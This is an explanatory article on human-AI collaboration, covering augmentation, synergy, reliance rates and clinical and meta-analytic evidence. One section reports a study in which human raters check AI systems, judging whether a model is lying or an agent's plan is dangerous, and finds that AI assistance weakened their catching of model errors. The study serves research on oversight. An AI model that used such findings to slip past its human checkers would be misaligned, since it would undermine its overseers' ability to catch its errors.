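# Keeping humans in the loop: when combining people and AI helps, and when it does harm

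## What hybrid intelligence and "human in the loop" mean

A radiologist and an AI system read the same mammogram, an X-ray used to screen for breast cancer. The AI marks an area as likely to be abnormal. The radiologist examines the image, considers the patient's history and decides whether to call the patient back for more tests. People and AI systems now both contribute to many decisions in medicine, finance and government, and whoever set up the process usually expects the two together to do better than either would alone. Researchers use many terms for these arrangements, and use them loosely, but the mammogram example is enough to define most of them.

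The radiologist here is a *human in the loop*, a person who takes part in or must approve each decision an AI system contributes to. No patient gets a recall letter or an all-clear until the radiologist has decided. The radiologist receives *AI advice*, meaning that the AI recommends an answer and the person makes the final decision. The hospital could instead let the AI clear every scan that shows nothing unusual and send only the rest to the radiologist. That would be *delegation*, in which one party, either the person or the AI, hands a case to the other to decide alone.

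### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose (the figures are invented) that the radiologist judges 70% of scans correctly alone and 76% with AI advice, while the AI alone judges 80% correctly. The six-point improvement is *augmentation*, which means that the person does better with AI than alone. There is no *synergy*, which requires the combination to beat both the person alone and the AI alone. A hospital that measured only the radiologist's improvement would report a success, even though the pair makes four more errors per hundred scans than the AI alone.

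Synergy is possible only if the person and the AI differ in what they know or get wrong. These differences are their *complementarity*. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each judge whether 100 scans are suspicious or clear. Both are right on 60, only the radiologist is right on 10, only the AI is right on 20, and both are wrong on the last 10. The share of cases where only the person is right, here 10%, is the *opportunity*, and the share where only the AI is right, here 20%, is the *risk*. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 90. A radiologist who scores 76 with the AI's advice has settled 16 of the 30 disagreements correctly, perhaps by keeping the right answer in 5 of the 10 and accepting the AI's in 11 of the 20. The other 5 of the 10 are *overreliance*, accepting wrong AI advice, and the other 9 of the 20 are *underreliance*, rejecting correct AI advice. Complementarity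 therefore makes synergy possible but does not ensure it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) use "complementarity" differently, to mean the synergy itself.

When the radiologist is right and the more accurate AI is wrong, it is often because the radiologist knows something that the AI does not. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes software that calculates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions will be available. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can correct the estimate. Andreas Fügener and colleagues, who found that people advised by the same AI became more accurate and more alike, call this *unique human knowledge*. Using it well takes *metaknowledge*, which is knowing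 which cases one can judge correctly. *Deskilling* is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after doing it with AI. In the example, the radiologist's unaided score would fall below 70%, and nobody would notice as long as the AI kept running.

### Three tests of hybrid intelligence

Researchers were comparing human and mechanical judgement before modern AI. *Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues, 2019) cites the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 work for the finding that even very simple statistical models predict uncertain outcomes better than experts do. The hope of a partnership is nearly as old. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Joseph Licklider's 1960 vision of "man-computer symbiosis", in which computers would add to human intellect as well as automate tasks.

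Dellermann and colleagues define hybrid intelligence as the ability to reach complex goals by combining human and artificial intelligence, get better results than either could alone, and keep improving as the two learn from each other.

The work must be collective, meaning that the person and the AI work on the same task towards one overall goal, even if their immediate aims differ. The mammogram readers meet this test. In *Revisiting Citizen Science Through the Lens of Hybrid Intelligence*, Rafner, Gajdacz and colleagues (2021) applied the tests to research projects staffed by volunteers. They ruled out AI that only selects tasks for people, since it does not work on the task itself. By that reasoning, software that only chose which scan the radiologist should open next would not qualify.

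The results must be superior, which is synergy under another name. At 76% against the AI's 80%, the radiologist and the AI fail.

The person and the AI must both improve by learning from each other. Dellermann and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go from expert human moves and later played moves that changed how professionals play. The example illustrates mutual learning better than joint work, because the professionals were AlphaGo's opponents.

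Mutual learning is the test that deployed systems most clearly fail. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that today's decision systems run on models whose training has ended, and they judge systems that learn interactively from their users to be far from deployment where the consequences are serious. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance in December 2024 on updating AI medical devices after authorisation, the trade news site Healthcare Dive described the devices then on the market as "locked", unable to adapt over time. The guidance covers change plans that a manufacturer agrees with the agency in advance, so that certain later updates need no new application. By the end of 2024, 15 of 1,016 authorised AI devices had such a plan, according to Carvalho and colleagues (2025). A study of the years 2023 to 2025 by Patryk Dabek and colleagues,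 summarised in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, found that most manufacturers still did not use them. These counts are only a rough guide to whether devices learn from their users, because a manufacturer can also retrain its model and apply again without a plan, and may never use doctors' corrections even if it has one.

The learning also does not have to be instant. Rafner and colleagues accept a model that stays fixed during use, as long as its makers retrain it every few weeks or months on what its users have contributed. They contrast this with the common fixed tool that is trained on outside data and cannot learn from its users, although they can learn from it. An example is software that suggests species names for a volunteer's photograph.

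Many systems fail the test of superior results too. Turchi and colleagues report that people usually do better with AI than alone, but that studies showing synergy are rare. They add that even the collective work tends to be limited, because in most systems people "validate, override, or defer to AI recommendations". *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, a 2025 systematic review, supports this view. Rafner and colleagues concluded that few projects met all three tests.

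This definition is deliberately strict and excludes nearly everything. Aarhus University's *Hybrid Intelligence* page says its research centre adopted it to separate hybrid intelligence from neighbouring ideas such as human-in-the-loop AI. A buyer cannot install superior results or mutual learning, because they are outcomes, and only measurement can show whether they have occurred.

### In, on and out of the loop

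*A Multi-Dimensional Development and Deployment Framework for Hybrid Intelligence* (Sherson, Rabecq and colleagues, 2023) sorts arrangements into four patterns. The table applies each to the mammograms.

| Pattern | What the person does | With the mammograms | What can go wrong, or what it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Nothing in the individual case; suits pure prediction where failure seems cheap | The AI sorts scans by image quality and no one checks | If the AI also makes the decisions: resistance from users and catastrophic unintended outcomes |
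| Human on the loop | Supervises a heavily automated process and judges its output, because failure would be serious | The AI issues results; a radiologist watches them and can step in | Slower feedback than full automation, though perhaps less resistance |
| Human in the loop | Contributes judgement continuously as part of the task | The radiologist decides each case with AI advice | Deskilling, if the organisation pays no attention to it |
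| Hybrid intelligence (a special case of human in the loop) | Keeps a high degree of control while the AI automates many sub-tasks; both learn | The radiologist decides, the AI explains its markings, and confirmed diagnoses feed its retraining | Close involvement of users, deliberate collection of feedback, changes across several departments |

The distinction between "in the loop" and "on the loop" causes the most confusion. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) bases it on frequency: a person in the loop takes part in most or all decisions, and a person on the loop takes over only when something fails or surprises. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) offer a sharper rule based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision is made, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. A person on the loop is a "switch", who can redirect the process but isn't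 needed for it to run, so the decision goes ahead anyway. An AI that acts only once a human approves therefore has a human in the loop, while one that acts unless a human vetoes within thirty seconds has a human on the loop, though the two may look almost alike on a screen. If every result must wait for a supervisor's signature, the supervisor is in the loop, whatever their job title.

The rule applies to individual decisions, not whole products. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the same driver is in the loop for lane changes, which need confirmation, and on the loop for the route, which the driver can override. Emergency braking happens too fast for either, so the driver can at most adjust the settings beforehand.

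In machine learning, "human in the loop" also often refers to people who help build a model, for instance by labelling images. A radiologist who labels ten thousand old scans is in the loop in this sense, but has no say in any patient's care. Wilson and colleagues think the metaphor does more harm than good for decision systems. An operator steering a remote machine is in a real loop, because the operator sends it commands and its sensors send information back. The outcome of a decision about a patient or a loan, however, does not routinely flow back to the sources of the information used to make it. They call the loose use of the phrase "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, and advise anyone who encounters it to ask whether the human is there for training or for decisions, and what evidence shows that the human has any effect. The phrase is too well established to drop, but those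 are the right questions to ask a supplier.

*Hybrid Intelligence in Action* (Ciftci, Stahmann and Janiesch, 2025), a taxonomy presented at the European Conference on Information Systems (ECIS), covers the cognitive, executive and autonomous capabilities that people and AI can each contribute, as well as the structure of the interaction and the balance of control. Including capabilities helps distinguish systems in which the person has the same position. For example, two hospitals may both have a radiologist in the loop, but in one the AI only interprets images, while in the other it also books the follow-up appointment or begins work without a request. The taxonomy does not show which designs perform well.

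### Why the division of work does not stay fixed

Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, argue that organisations must choose among these patterns repeatedly, not just once. They contrast automation, in which machines take over a human task, with augmentation, meaning close joint work between people and machines, whether or not it improves anyone's results. Three influential business books had told managers to prefer augmentation. Raisch and Krakowski agree that the two are alternatives for a single task at a given moment, but argue that over time each tends to lead to the other.

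At JP Morgan Chase, personnel managers worked with an AI system for a year to find out what predicted a candidate's later performance, and to remove predictors that were statistically biased or socially unacceptable. The bank then automated the assessment. But the criteria came from data about past employees. If bankers come to need data-science skills, which played no part in those data, the automated assessment will work less well, and people will have to work through the problem with the AI system again.

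Automating one task also changes the tasks around it. Perfumers at the fragrance company Symrise worked for two years with an AI system and a database of 1.7 million fragrances, until the system could generate new formulas on its own. The perfumers now enter what each customer wants, then choose among the formulas and refine them with the system, sometimes over hundreds of rounds. Similarly, if a hospital let an AI clear its unremarkable mammograms, its radiologists would face a harder mix of scans, and someone would have to decide what counts as unremarkable and revisit that decision when the scanners changed.

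Raisch and Krakowski call this relationship a paradox, with a trap on each side. An organisation that automates and lets its experts leave or fall out of practice loses the skill it needs to change the process later. One that insists on joint work everywhere spends heavily, keeps its people's biases, and may respond to each failure by spending more. The argument rests on theory and two company examples, so it shows how the cycle can arise but not how often it does. They also claim that technical limits rule out full automation of complex managerial work for the foreseeable future. That claim reflects the AI of 2021 and deserves little weight now, but the cycle doesn't depend on it, because the cycle only requires that conditions change after the people who understood the task have left.

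### Reasons for keeping a person

Whether to keep a person in the loop depends on what the person is there to do, which Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely specify. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, taking over in a breakdown, giving reasons to the people affected, bearing responsibility, slowing a process down and protecting jobs. Several of the nine have nothing to do with accuracy. For someone arranging the work, the reasons most worth distinguishing are accuracy, protection against rare disasters, legal responsibility and the preservation of skill, because an arrangement that serves one can fail another.

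Organizations usually keep a human in the loop to improve accuracy. Michigan's unemployment agency once used a system called MIDAS that accused people of benefit fraud and began to seize their tax refunds and wages with no human involvement. An audit found that 93% of its findings were wrong, compared with 44% in cases that a person had reviewed. This was not a controlled experiment, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the others, but the gap is large enough to suggest that review helped, even though nearly half of the accusations in reviewed cases were still wrong.

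Catching rare disasters calls for a different approach. Say a scanner fault spoils the AI's reading of 50 mammograms out of 10,000. Average accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, which people may not notice, but 50 patients are in danger. A radiologist might catch the fault, but if the radiologist decides every case, at 76% accuracy against the AI's 80%, the hospital accepts 400 additional errors to guard against those 50. A person on the loop who watched for strange runs of results would add fewer errors, if that person could stay alert. Baum and Laux warn that supervisors must stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from doing the work.

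Legal responsibility needs a named person, and the law sometimes requires one. A radiologist who signs three hundred AI reports in an afternoon takes responsibility for them but contributes very little else. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for someone who takes the blame without any real power over the outcome. One of their cases is the US Navy destroyer *McCain*, which collided after steering was transferred between control stations unnoticed. The notice showing which station had control was in type so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting its destroyers with a modified version of the same navigation system, which kept most of the design that contributed to the accident.

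The nine roles don't include preserving skill. The closest is protecting jobs, but a person can keep a job while losing the ability to do it. Preserving skill can also reduce accuracy. If the radiologist in the example read one scan in ten without AI advice to stay in practice, average accuracy would drop from 76% to 75.4%. That drop may be worth accepting to have someone who can still read a mammogram when the system is down, but a hospital that tracked only accuracy would miss this benefit.

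Research has covered these reasons unevenly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, found that researchers usually judged effectiveness by short-term performance on the task. They often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested either. A hospital that keeps its radiologist mainly to be accountable for mistakes, or to step in when the system fails, will mostly have to find out for itself whether this works.

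## Measuring what a person could add to an AI

A hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists add accuracy to an AI needs three records for each test scan: the radiologist's answer before seeing any advice, the AI's answer, and the radiologist's final decision. It also needs the correct diagnosis, for instance from a biopsy or a later scan. All the records must cover the same scans, because the hospital can't tell from average scores on different sets whether the radiologist and the AI miss the same cancers. Whoever determines the correct diagnosis should not see the AI's reading, or the AI will appear more accurate than it is.

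Asking people for an unaided answer first may change how they treat the AI's advice, because they have already committed to an answer. If radiologists will see the AI's markings from the start in daily practice, the hospital should test a second group that sees them from the start and compare the two groups' final scores.

### Opportunity, risk and the ceiling

The first two records fill in a table of who was right. For the 100 scans in the earlier example it looks like this:

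| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 60 | 10 (opportunity) |
| Radiologist wrong | 20 (risk) | 10 |

The *ceiling* is the score of someone who always sides with whichever of the two is right. It equals the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, here 80 + 10 = 90%. The most a pair can gain over its better member is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, here ten points.

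A hospital can estimate what radiologists could add to an AI without a live trial, by running the AI on old scans that radiologists have already read and whose outcomes are known. If the radiologists were almost never right where the AI was wrong, no training or screen design will make the two together much more accurate than the AI alone, and the hospital needs some other reason to keep a person in the loop.

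Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that the final answers can beat the ceiling only by including an answer that neither the person nor the AI gave. That is easy when the answer is a number. If a tumour measures 20 mm, and the radiologist estimates 17 mm and the AI 24 mm, their average of 20.5 mm is closer than either estimate. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether to recall a patient, Ferrario shows that replacing the two probabilities with one between them does not beat the ceiling under the usual ways of scoring a forecast.

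### The condition for synergy

The third record, the final decision, shows how much of the opportunity the pair used. Let *k* be the share of opportunity cases in which the person's correct answer stands, and *a* the share of risk cases in which the person adopts the AI's correct answer. If the final answer always follows one of the two, then

pair's accuracy = both right + *k* × opportunity + *a* × risk.

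The AI alone scores "both right" plus the risk. The person alone scores "both right" plus the opportunity. Subtracting each of these from the pair's accuracy gives two conditions:

- The pair beats the AI if *k* × opportunity is greater than (1 − *a*) × risk.
- The pair beats the person if *a* × risk is greater than (1 − *k*) × opportunity.

A person and an AI together outperform the AI alone only if the person corrects more AI errors than the number of correct AI answers they reject. The pair outperforms the person alone only if the AI's advice corrects more of the person's errors than it introduces. In the example, the radiologist corrected 5 AI errors but rejected 9 correct answers, so the pair scored four points lower than the AI alone. The AI's advice corrected 11 of the radiologist's errors and introduced 5, so the pair scored six points higher than the radiologist alone.

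Both conditions can hold only if *k* and *a* add up to more than 1, so their sum is a quick check. If a radiologist settled disagreements with the AI by tossing a coin, *k* and *a* would both be 0.5. If the radiologist instead accepted the AI's answer in 70% of disagreements, regardless of the scan, *k* would be 0.3 and *a* would be 0.7. In both cases the sum is 1, and the radiologist would score between their unaided accuracy and the AI's.

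Estimating the two rates takes a fair number of cases. With 200 scans and an opportunity of 10%, *k* is estimated from about 20 scans, so a true rate of 80% could easily come out as 65% or 95%.

### What human committees could add on AI safety tasks

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) filled in this table for 3,957 items from eight datasets. Most of the tasks resemble checking AI systems: deciding whether a model is lying, whether an agent's plan is dangerous, or whether a factual answer is right. They recruited raters through Prolific, an online platform, and analysed 35,613 judgements from 416 of them. Three people judged each item unaided, three judged it with one kind of AI help, and three judged it with another. The most common answer in each group counted as the group's answer.

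Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items and the unaided committees on 62.5%. Both were right on 49.8%, only the committee on 12.7% (the opportunity), and only Sonnet on 15.5% (the risk). At least one of them was right on 78.0% of items, which is the ceiling for combining them and almost 13 points above Sonnet alone.

People do not always know which party to believe. To see what ordinary use of advice might achieve, take a *k* of 0.80 and an *a* of 0.34, average rates that Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured on other tasks. The pair then scores

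49.8 + 0.80 × 12.7 + 0.34 × 15.5 = 65.2%.

The pair beats the committee by 2.7 points, which is augmentation but not synergy. The person corrects AI errors on 10.16% of items and rejects correct AI answers on 10.23%, so the pair finishes 0.07 points below Sonnet. If people adopted 35% of the correct advice instead of 34%, the pair would finish slightly above Sonnet. The difference would be negligible, so the size of the gap matters more than its sign. The rates describe individuals doing other work, so the calculation illustrates the method and does not predict what these raters would have done.

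Shi and colleagues tested two ways of helping the raters. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, with short reasons but without stating its confidence. In the second, Google's Gemini split the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Average committee accuracy changed little, from 62.5% unaided to 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the split task.

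The averages don't show how much accuracy the committees lost on the items that the models got wrong. It fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on Sonnet's errors with the candidate answers, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on Gemini's errors with the split task. On the items that the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points respectively. Help from Sonnet therefore cut the opportunity from 12.7% to about 7% and the ceiling from 78% to about 72%. With Gemini, the committees became two points more accurate, but the ceiling fell from 76.6% to about 71%. A manager who tracked only the raters' accuracy would have called this a success and missed that the raters had lost about two-fifths of what they could add.

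The raters' behaviour suggests why. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection dataset and 16% on one about preferences between replies. On a dataset of cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its work. Accuracy also dropped on dangerous agent plans, where mistakes matter more, from 89.7% to 81.2% with one kind of help and 84.9% with the other, while it rose on safe plans.

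In these comparisons, Shi and colleagues could not establish that they had assigned raters to the conditions at random. Their assistants also lacked web search, which the comparison models had on two of the datasets. On one of those two, the committees scored 26.3 points lower with the candidate answers. Still, a drop of about 15 points with two models and two kinds of help is hard to attribute to chance. The opportunity of 12.7% needs more careful interpretation, because they kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. They discarded some on which it scored about 96%, where a person could have added at most four points. Their raters were also online workers, and specialists might add more.

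Another way to use the opportunity is to collect both answers and let software choose between them. Shi and colleagues tried this in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Some of their rules chose the answer given with more confidence, and others used the human's answer only when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. Even the best rule for each combination, picked after seeing the results, scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI.

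The signals the rules relied on were weak. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one 73% of the time, and Gemini's was 68% of the time. Agreement within the committee was higher for the correct answer 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A language model that read only the question and decided who should answer it did no better than the AI alone. It followed rules drawn from an earlier study of where people had the advantage, and those patterns did not carry over. A router trained on records of who had been right beat both the person and the AI on two of the eight datasets, with a small open model as the AI. An organisation therefore needs its own table, because another organisation's may not describe its cases.

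Shi and colleagues also caught two mistakes in their own data that others could easily repeat. On one dataset, the unaided committees had about seven members each because they included leftover answers from an earlier collection, while the assisted committees had about three. Larger committees vote more accurately, and this difference alone reversed the apparent effect of the help. On another dataset, their software discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but only 0.08% of the answers from the split-task condition. This explained most of the split task's apparent advantage there.

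### How clinicians used correct and incorrect advice

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reach the same two conditions from a more detailed record. They mark the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision as right or wrong, which gives eight "reliance patterns". Four of these describe disagreements, which are the cases that *k* and *a* count. In two more, the person and the AI agree and the final decision matches their answers. In the last two, both are right but the final decision is wrong, or both are wrong but the final decision is right.

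They call the first condition Human Correction and the second Algorithmic Correction, and prove that the two together amount to synergy if the final decision always follows the human and the AI when they agree. If the AI is more accurate than the human, Human Correction is enough by itself, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the human. If some final decisions follow neither the human nor the AI, the pair may also have losses to make up. These arise when the pair rejects a correct answer that both had agreed on more often than it corrects a wrong one.

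Campagner and colleagues then apply this to seven clinical studies in which clinicians answered first, saw the advice and decided. Their counts yield the following rates:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | *k* | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 0.85 | 0.37 |
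| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The last three show synergy, and in all three the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI alone was more accurate than both the clinicians and the pair. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that people can come to rely too much on a strong AI and gradually lose the habit of correcting it.

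The counts do not fit that explanation well. In the four failures, clinicians kept 85% to 91% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, so they rarely gave in to bad advice. But they adopted correct advice only 16% to 41% of the time. The trap seems to come from the mix of cases. A more accurate AI produces more risk cases than opportunity cases, so a reluctance to take advice that does little harm with a weak AI does much more with a strong one.

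In both the small-bowel inflammation and ulcerative colitis studies, clinicians adopted about a third of the correct advice, and the risk was about 12%. But the opportunity was 9% for inflammation and 15% for colitis, and only in the colitis study did clinicians and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. A hospital that saw only the final scores might have sent the inflammation clinicians for training, even though the colitis clinicians gave up more of their correct answers.

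The evidence is limited because five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and all seven asked clinicians for their own answer first, which may have made them reluctant to change it. The nine-point gain on spinal X-rays comes from only seven orthopaedists and a dozen images.

### Why confidence is not enough

When two parties disagree, believing the more confident one can give worse results than always following the less accurate one, even if both judge their own confidence well. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that both parties are calibrated, meaning that of all the cases to which one of them gives a 90% probability, 90% turn out positive. They consider every fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or a no, and call a rule reliable if it never scores below the *less* accurate party. They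 show that every reliable rule amounts to always following the same party, with one exception.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A radiologist and an AI each give a probability of cancer for 150 scans.

- On 90 scans both give 90%, and all 90 patients have cancer.
- On 40 scans both give 20%, and 10 of the patients have cancer.
- On 20 scans one gives 90% and the other 20%, each being the confident one ten times, and no patient has cancer.

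Both are perfectly calibrated. Each gave 100 scans a 90% chance of cancer, and 90 of those showed it. Each gave the other 50 scans a 20% chance, and 10 of those showed it. Each alone is right on 130 of the 150 scans. They disagree on 20 scans, none of which showed cancer. A rule that follows the more confident party goes with the 90% estimate on all 20, so it is right on only 120 scans, fewer than either party alone. Averaging the probabilities gives 55% on those 20 scans, which also wrongly classifies them as cancer.

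Calibration shows how often each party is right overall, but not how often it is right when the other disagrees. The table of who was right records the second figure. Here it would show that the less confident party is always right when the two disagree, and a rule that sided with that party would reach 140, the highest score possible. One solution Peng and colleagues name is therefore to learn how the two parties' answers are related. Another is for the parties' errors to be independent, but nobody can guarantee that for a person and an AI.

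The exception is complete certainty. Following a calibrated party that is certain is always safe, so one party can make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. A physician who knows that a patient refuses blood transfusions has this certainty, but being 95% sure would not be enough.

### Giving the right party more weight

The theorem rules out guarantees, but it doesn't determine how well a particular person and algorithm can perform together. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, answer this by splitting cases into types and asking how much weight the person's judgement gets in each. They assume the pair's average error for each type lies between the person's and the algorithm's.

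In one example, a doctor and an algorithm each grade a disease from 0 to 5. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average, and the algorithm by 0.50. Half of the patients are type 1 and half are type 2.

| | Error on type 1 (doctor, algorithm) | Error on type 2 (doctor, algorithm) | Doctor's weight (type 1, type 2) | Pair's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the wrong places | 1.00, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
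| Trust in the right places | 1.00, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| The same trust, larger differences | 1.15, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

In the first row, the doctor relies on the algorithm mainly where it is worse, and the pair does worse than either alone. In the second row, the doctor relies on the algorithm in the right cases, but the pair still doesn't achieve synergy because the doctor and the algorithm are too alike. The pair beats the algorithm's 0.50 only in the third row.

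Donahue and colleagues give the exact requirement. The doctor's advantage on a type of case is the algorithm's error minus the doctor's error. The covariance between the doctor's weight and advantage measures how strongly the two rise and fall together. It must exceed the gap between the doctor's and the algorithm's average errors, multiplied by the doctor's average weight. That product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 in all three rows. The covariance is 0.100 in the second row and 0.175 in the third.

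If a doctor gives the algorithm the same weight on every case, the covariance is zero and the pair cannot achieve synergy in this model. No weighting can produce synergy if one party is at least as good as the other on every type of case. The result does not cover averaging numerical estimates, as with the tumour measurement, because errors in opposite directions can cancel and bring the average closer to the true value than either estimate, which the model's assumption excludes.

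Pairing a doctor with an AI can also make results worse for some patients. In the third row, the pair is off by 0.46 on type 2 patients, compared with 0.35 for the doctor alone. Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any pair that achieves synergy does no better than the unaided person on at least one type of case. If the types line up with age or ethnicity, a better average can hide worse care for one group. A hospital should therefore fill in a separate table for each group of patients it has reason to worry about.

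### Errors that people and AI share

How much a pair can gain also depends on whether its members fail on the same cases, which their average accuracies don't show. With the same accuracies but independent errors, Sonnet and the committees would have had an opportunity of about 22%. The actual figure was 12.7%, because both were wrong on 22% of items rather than the 13% expected by chance.

People and models share fewer errors than two models do. Shi and colleagues found that errors had a correlation of 0.41 between people and models, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Adding a person to one of the models therefore gave a higher ceiling than adding the other model.

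Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, found a similar pattern in a quite different task. They blurred 1,200 photographs at four levels and had 145 people and five image-recognition networks name what each showed. A statistical model then combined the answers and confidence of two parties at a time. The correlation in judgements was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. They estimated the correlation in underlying confidence, whereas Shi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers, so the order of the figures in the two studies matters more than how closely they match.

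Steyvers and colleagues applied an unusual standard by asking whether a person and a network together beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. This suits an organisation that will pay for a second opinion anyway. A mixed pair could win even when one member was clearly less accurate than the other, so an AI that is less accurate than a doctor may still be a better second reader than another doctor. But this worked only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy differences, and the range would have had limits even with no correlation between the two members. The AI systems of 2022 often fell within such a range. Where an AI now makes far fewer errors than the people beside it, a mixed pair will not win even if the correlation is low.

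Asking people to rate their confidence as low, medium or high takes almost no effort. In the study, it raised the accuracy of the mixed pairs on the most distorted images from 73.8% to 74.8%, even when the model already used the network's confidence and each party's typical mistakes.

### Whether accuracy is too narrow a measure

The measures described so far count right and wrong answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* argues that this leaves out much of what matters. Synergy is relative, so two poor judges can achieve it by being less bad together than either is alone. It can be measured only once the right answer is known, so it cannot help a doctor decide whose judgment to trust about a current patient. It ignores fairness, accountability and the strain of monitoring a machine. It also treats a tiny gain the same as a large one, regardless of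 what was needed to achieve it.

The paper accepts these points and gives synergy a smaller role. A patient has good reason to accept a result if it comes from a process that is usually right. A record of past synergy is one piece of evidence that a person and an AI form such a process. Other evidence includes that the task makes sense, that the AI has been tested on the relevant patients, and that staff are trained and report errors. The paper calls synergy's role "evidential rather than constitutive". A pair can also be reliable without synergy. Nobody can improve on a perfect AI, but a person who simply accepted its answers would still be part of a reliable process. The paper therefore advises regulators not to require synergy by law, since that would encourage organisations to chase a yes-or-no score.

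This is a fair answer, though it does not explain how to weigh one kind of evidence against another. The paper is more definite about cost. It takes the gain in accuracy and subtracts the cost of achieving it, multiplied by a rate that the organisation must choose and publish. Suppose a hospital decides that each extra hour of a radiologist's time must produce at least one more correct result. If joint reading yields two more correct results per hundred scans than the AI alone but takes five more hours, the net gain is 2 − 5 = −3, so the synergy does not justify the extra time. The paper's own example is a forensic laboratory where an examiner and a voice-recognition tool nearly always agree. Each further round of checking adds little accuracy, but the examiner must document it well enough to withstand cross-examination, which delays hearings.

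Accuracy also counts a missed cancer and a needless recall as one error each. An evaluator can instead fill in one table for patients with cancer and another for patients without it, then decide how many needless recalls are as bad as one missed cancer. The agent plans show why the separation matters. Raters with AI help approved more of the dangerous plans, but they judged the safe plans more accurately, which pushed their average accuracy up.

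## What experiments show about when combining helps

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) measured both synergy and augmentation in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many studies. They screened 5,126 papers for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106 such experiments in 74 papers and combined their 370 results.

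On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed these differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much scores typically vary between participants), with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The gain over people alone, called augmentation, was 0.64. The difference from the better of the two, called synergy, was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. If radiologists' scores had a standard deviation of ten points, a radiologist with AI would score about six points above the radiologist alone and two points below the better of the radiologist and the AI.

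Results varied widely around the averages. Of 315 results on the accuracy of decisions, 140 were positive for synergy. Chance accounts for only about 2% of the variation across all the results, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular hospital. The figure for augmentation may be too high. Gains over people alone were larger in small studies, which often means that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. There was no such pattern for synergy.

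### Which party was better alone

| Experiments in which | Results | Synergy (*g*) | Augmentation (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the AI was better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| the person was better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| people chose an option or gave a number | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| people created something open-ended | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| the AI explained its output | 142 | −0.25 | 0.62 |
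| the AI did not explain its output | 228 | −0.21 | 0.65 |
| the AI's confidence was on display | 101 | −0.12 | 0.59 |
| the AI's confidence was not on display | 269 | −0.29 | 0.66 |

The first two rows show by far the largest difference in synergy. The AI helped people most where it would have done better without them. (Both figures in the second row compare the pair with the person, and they differ only because they come from separate statistical models.)

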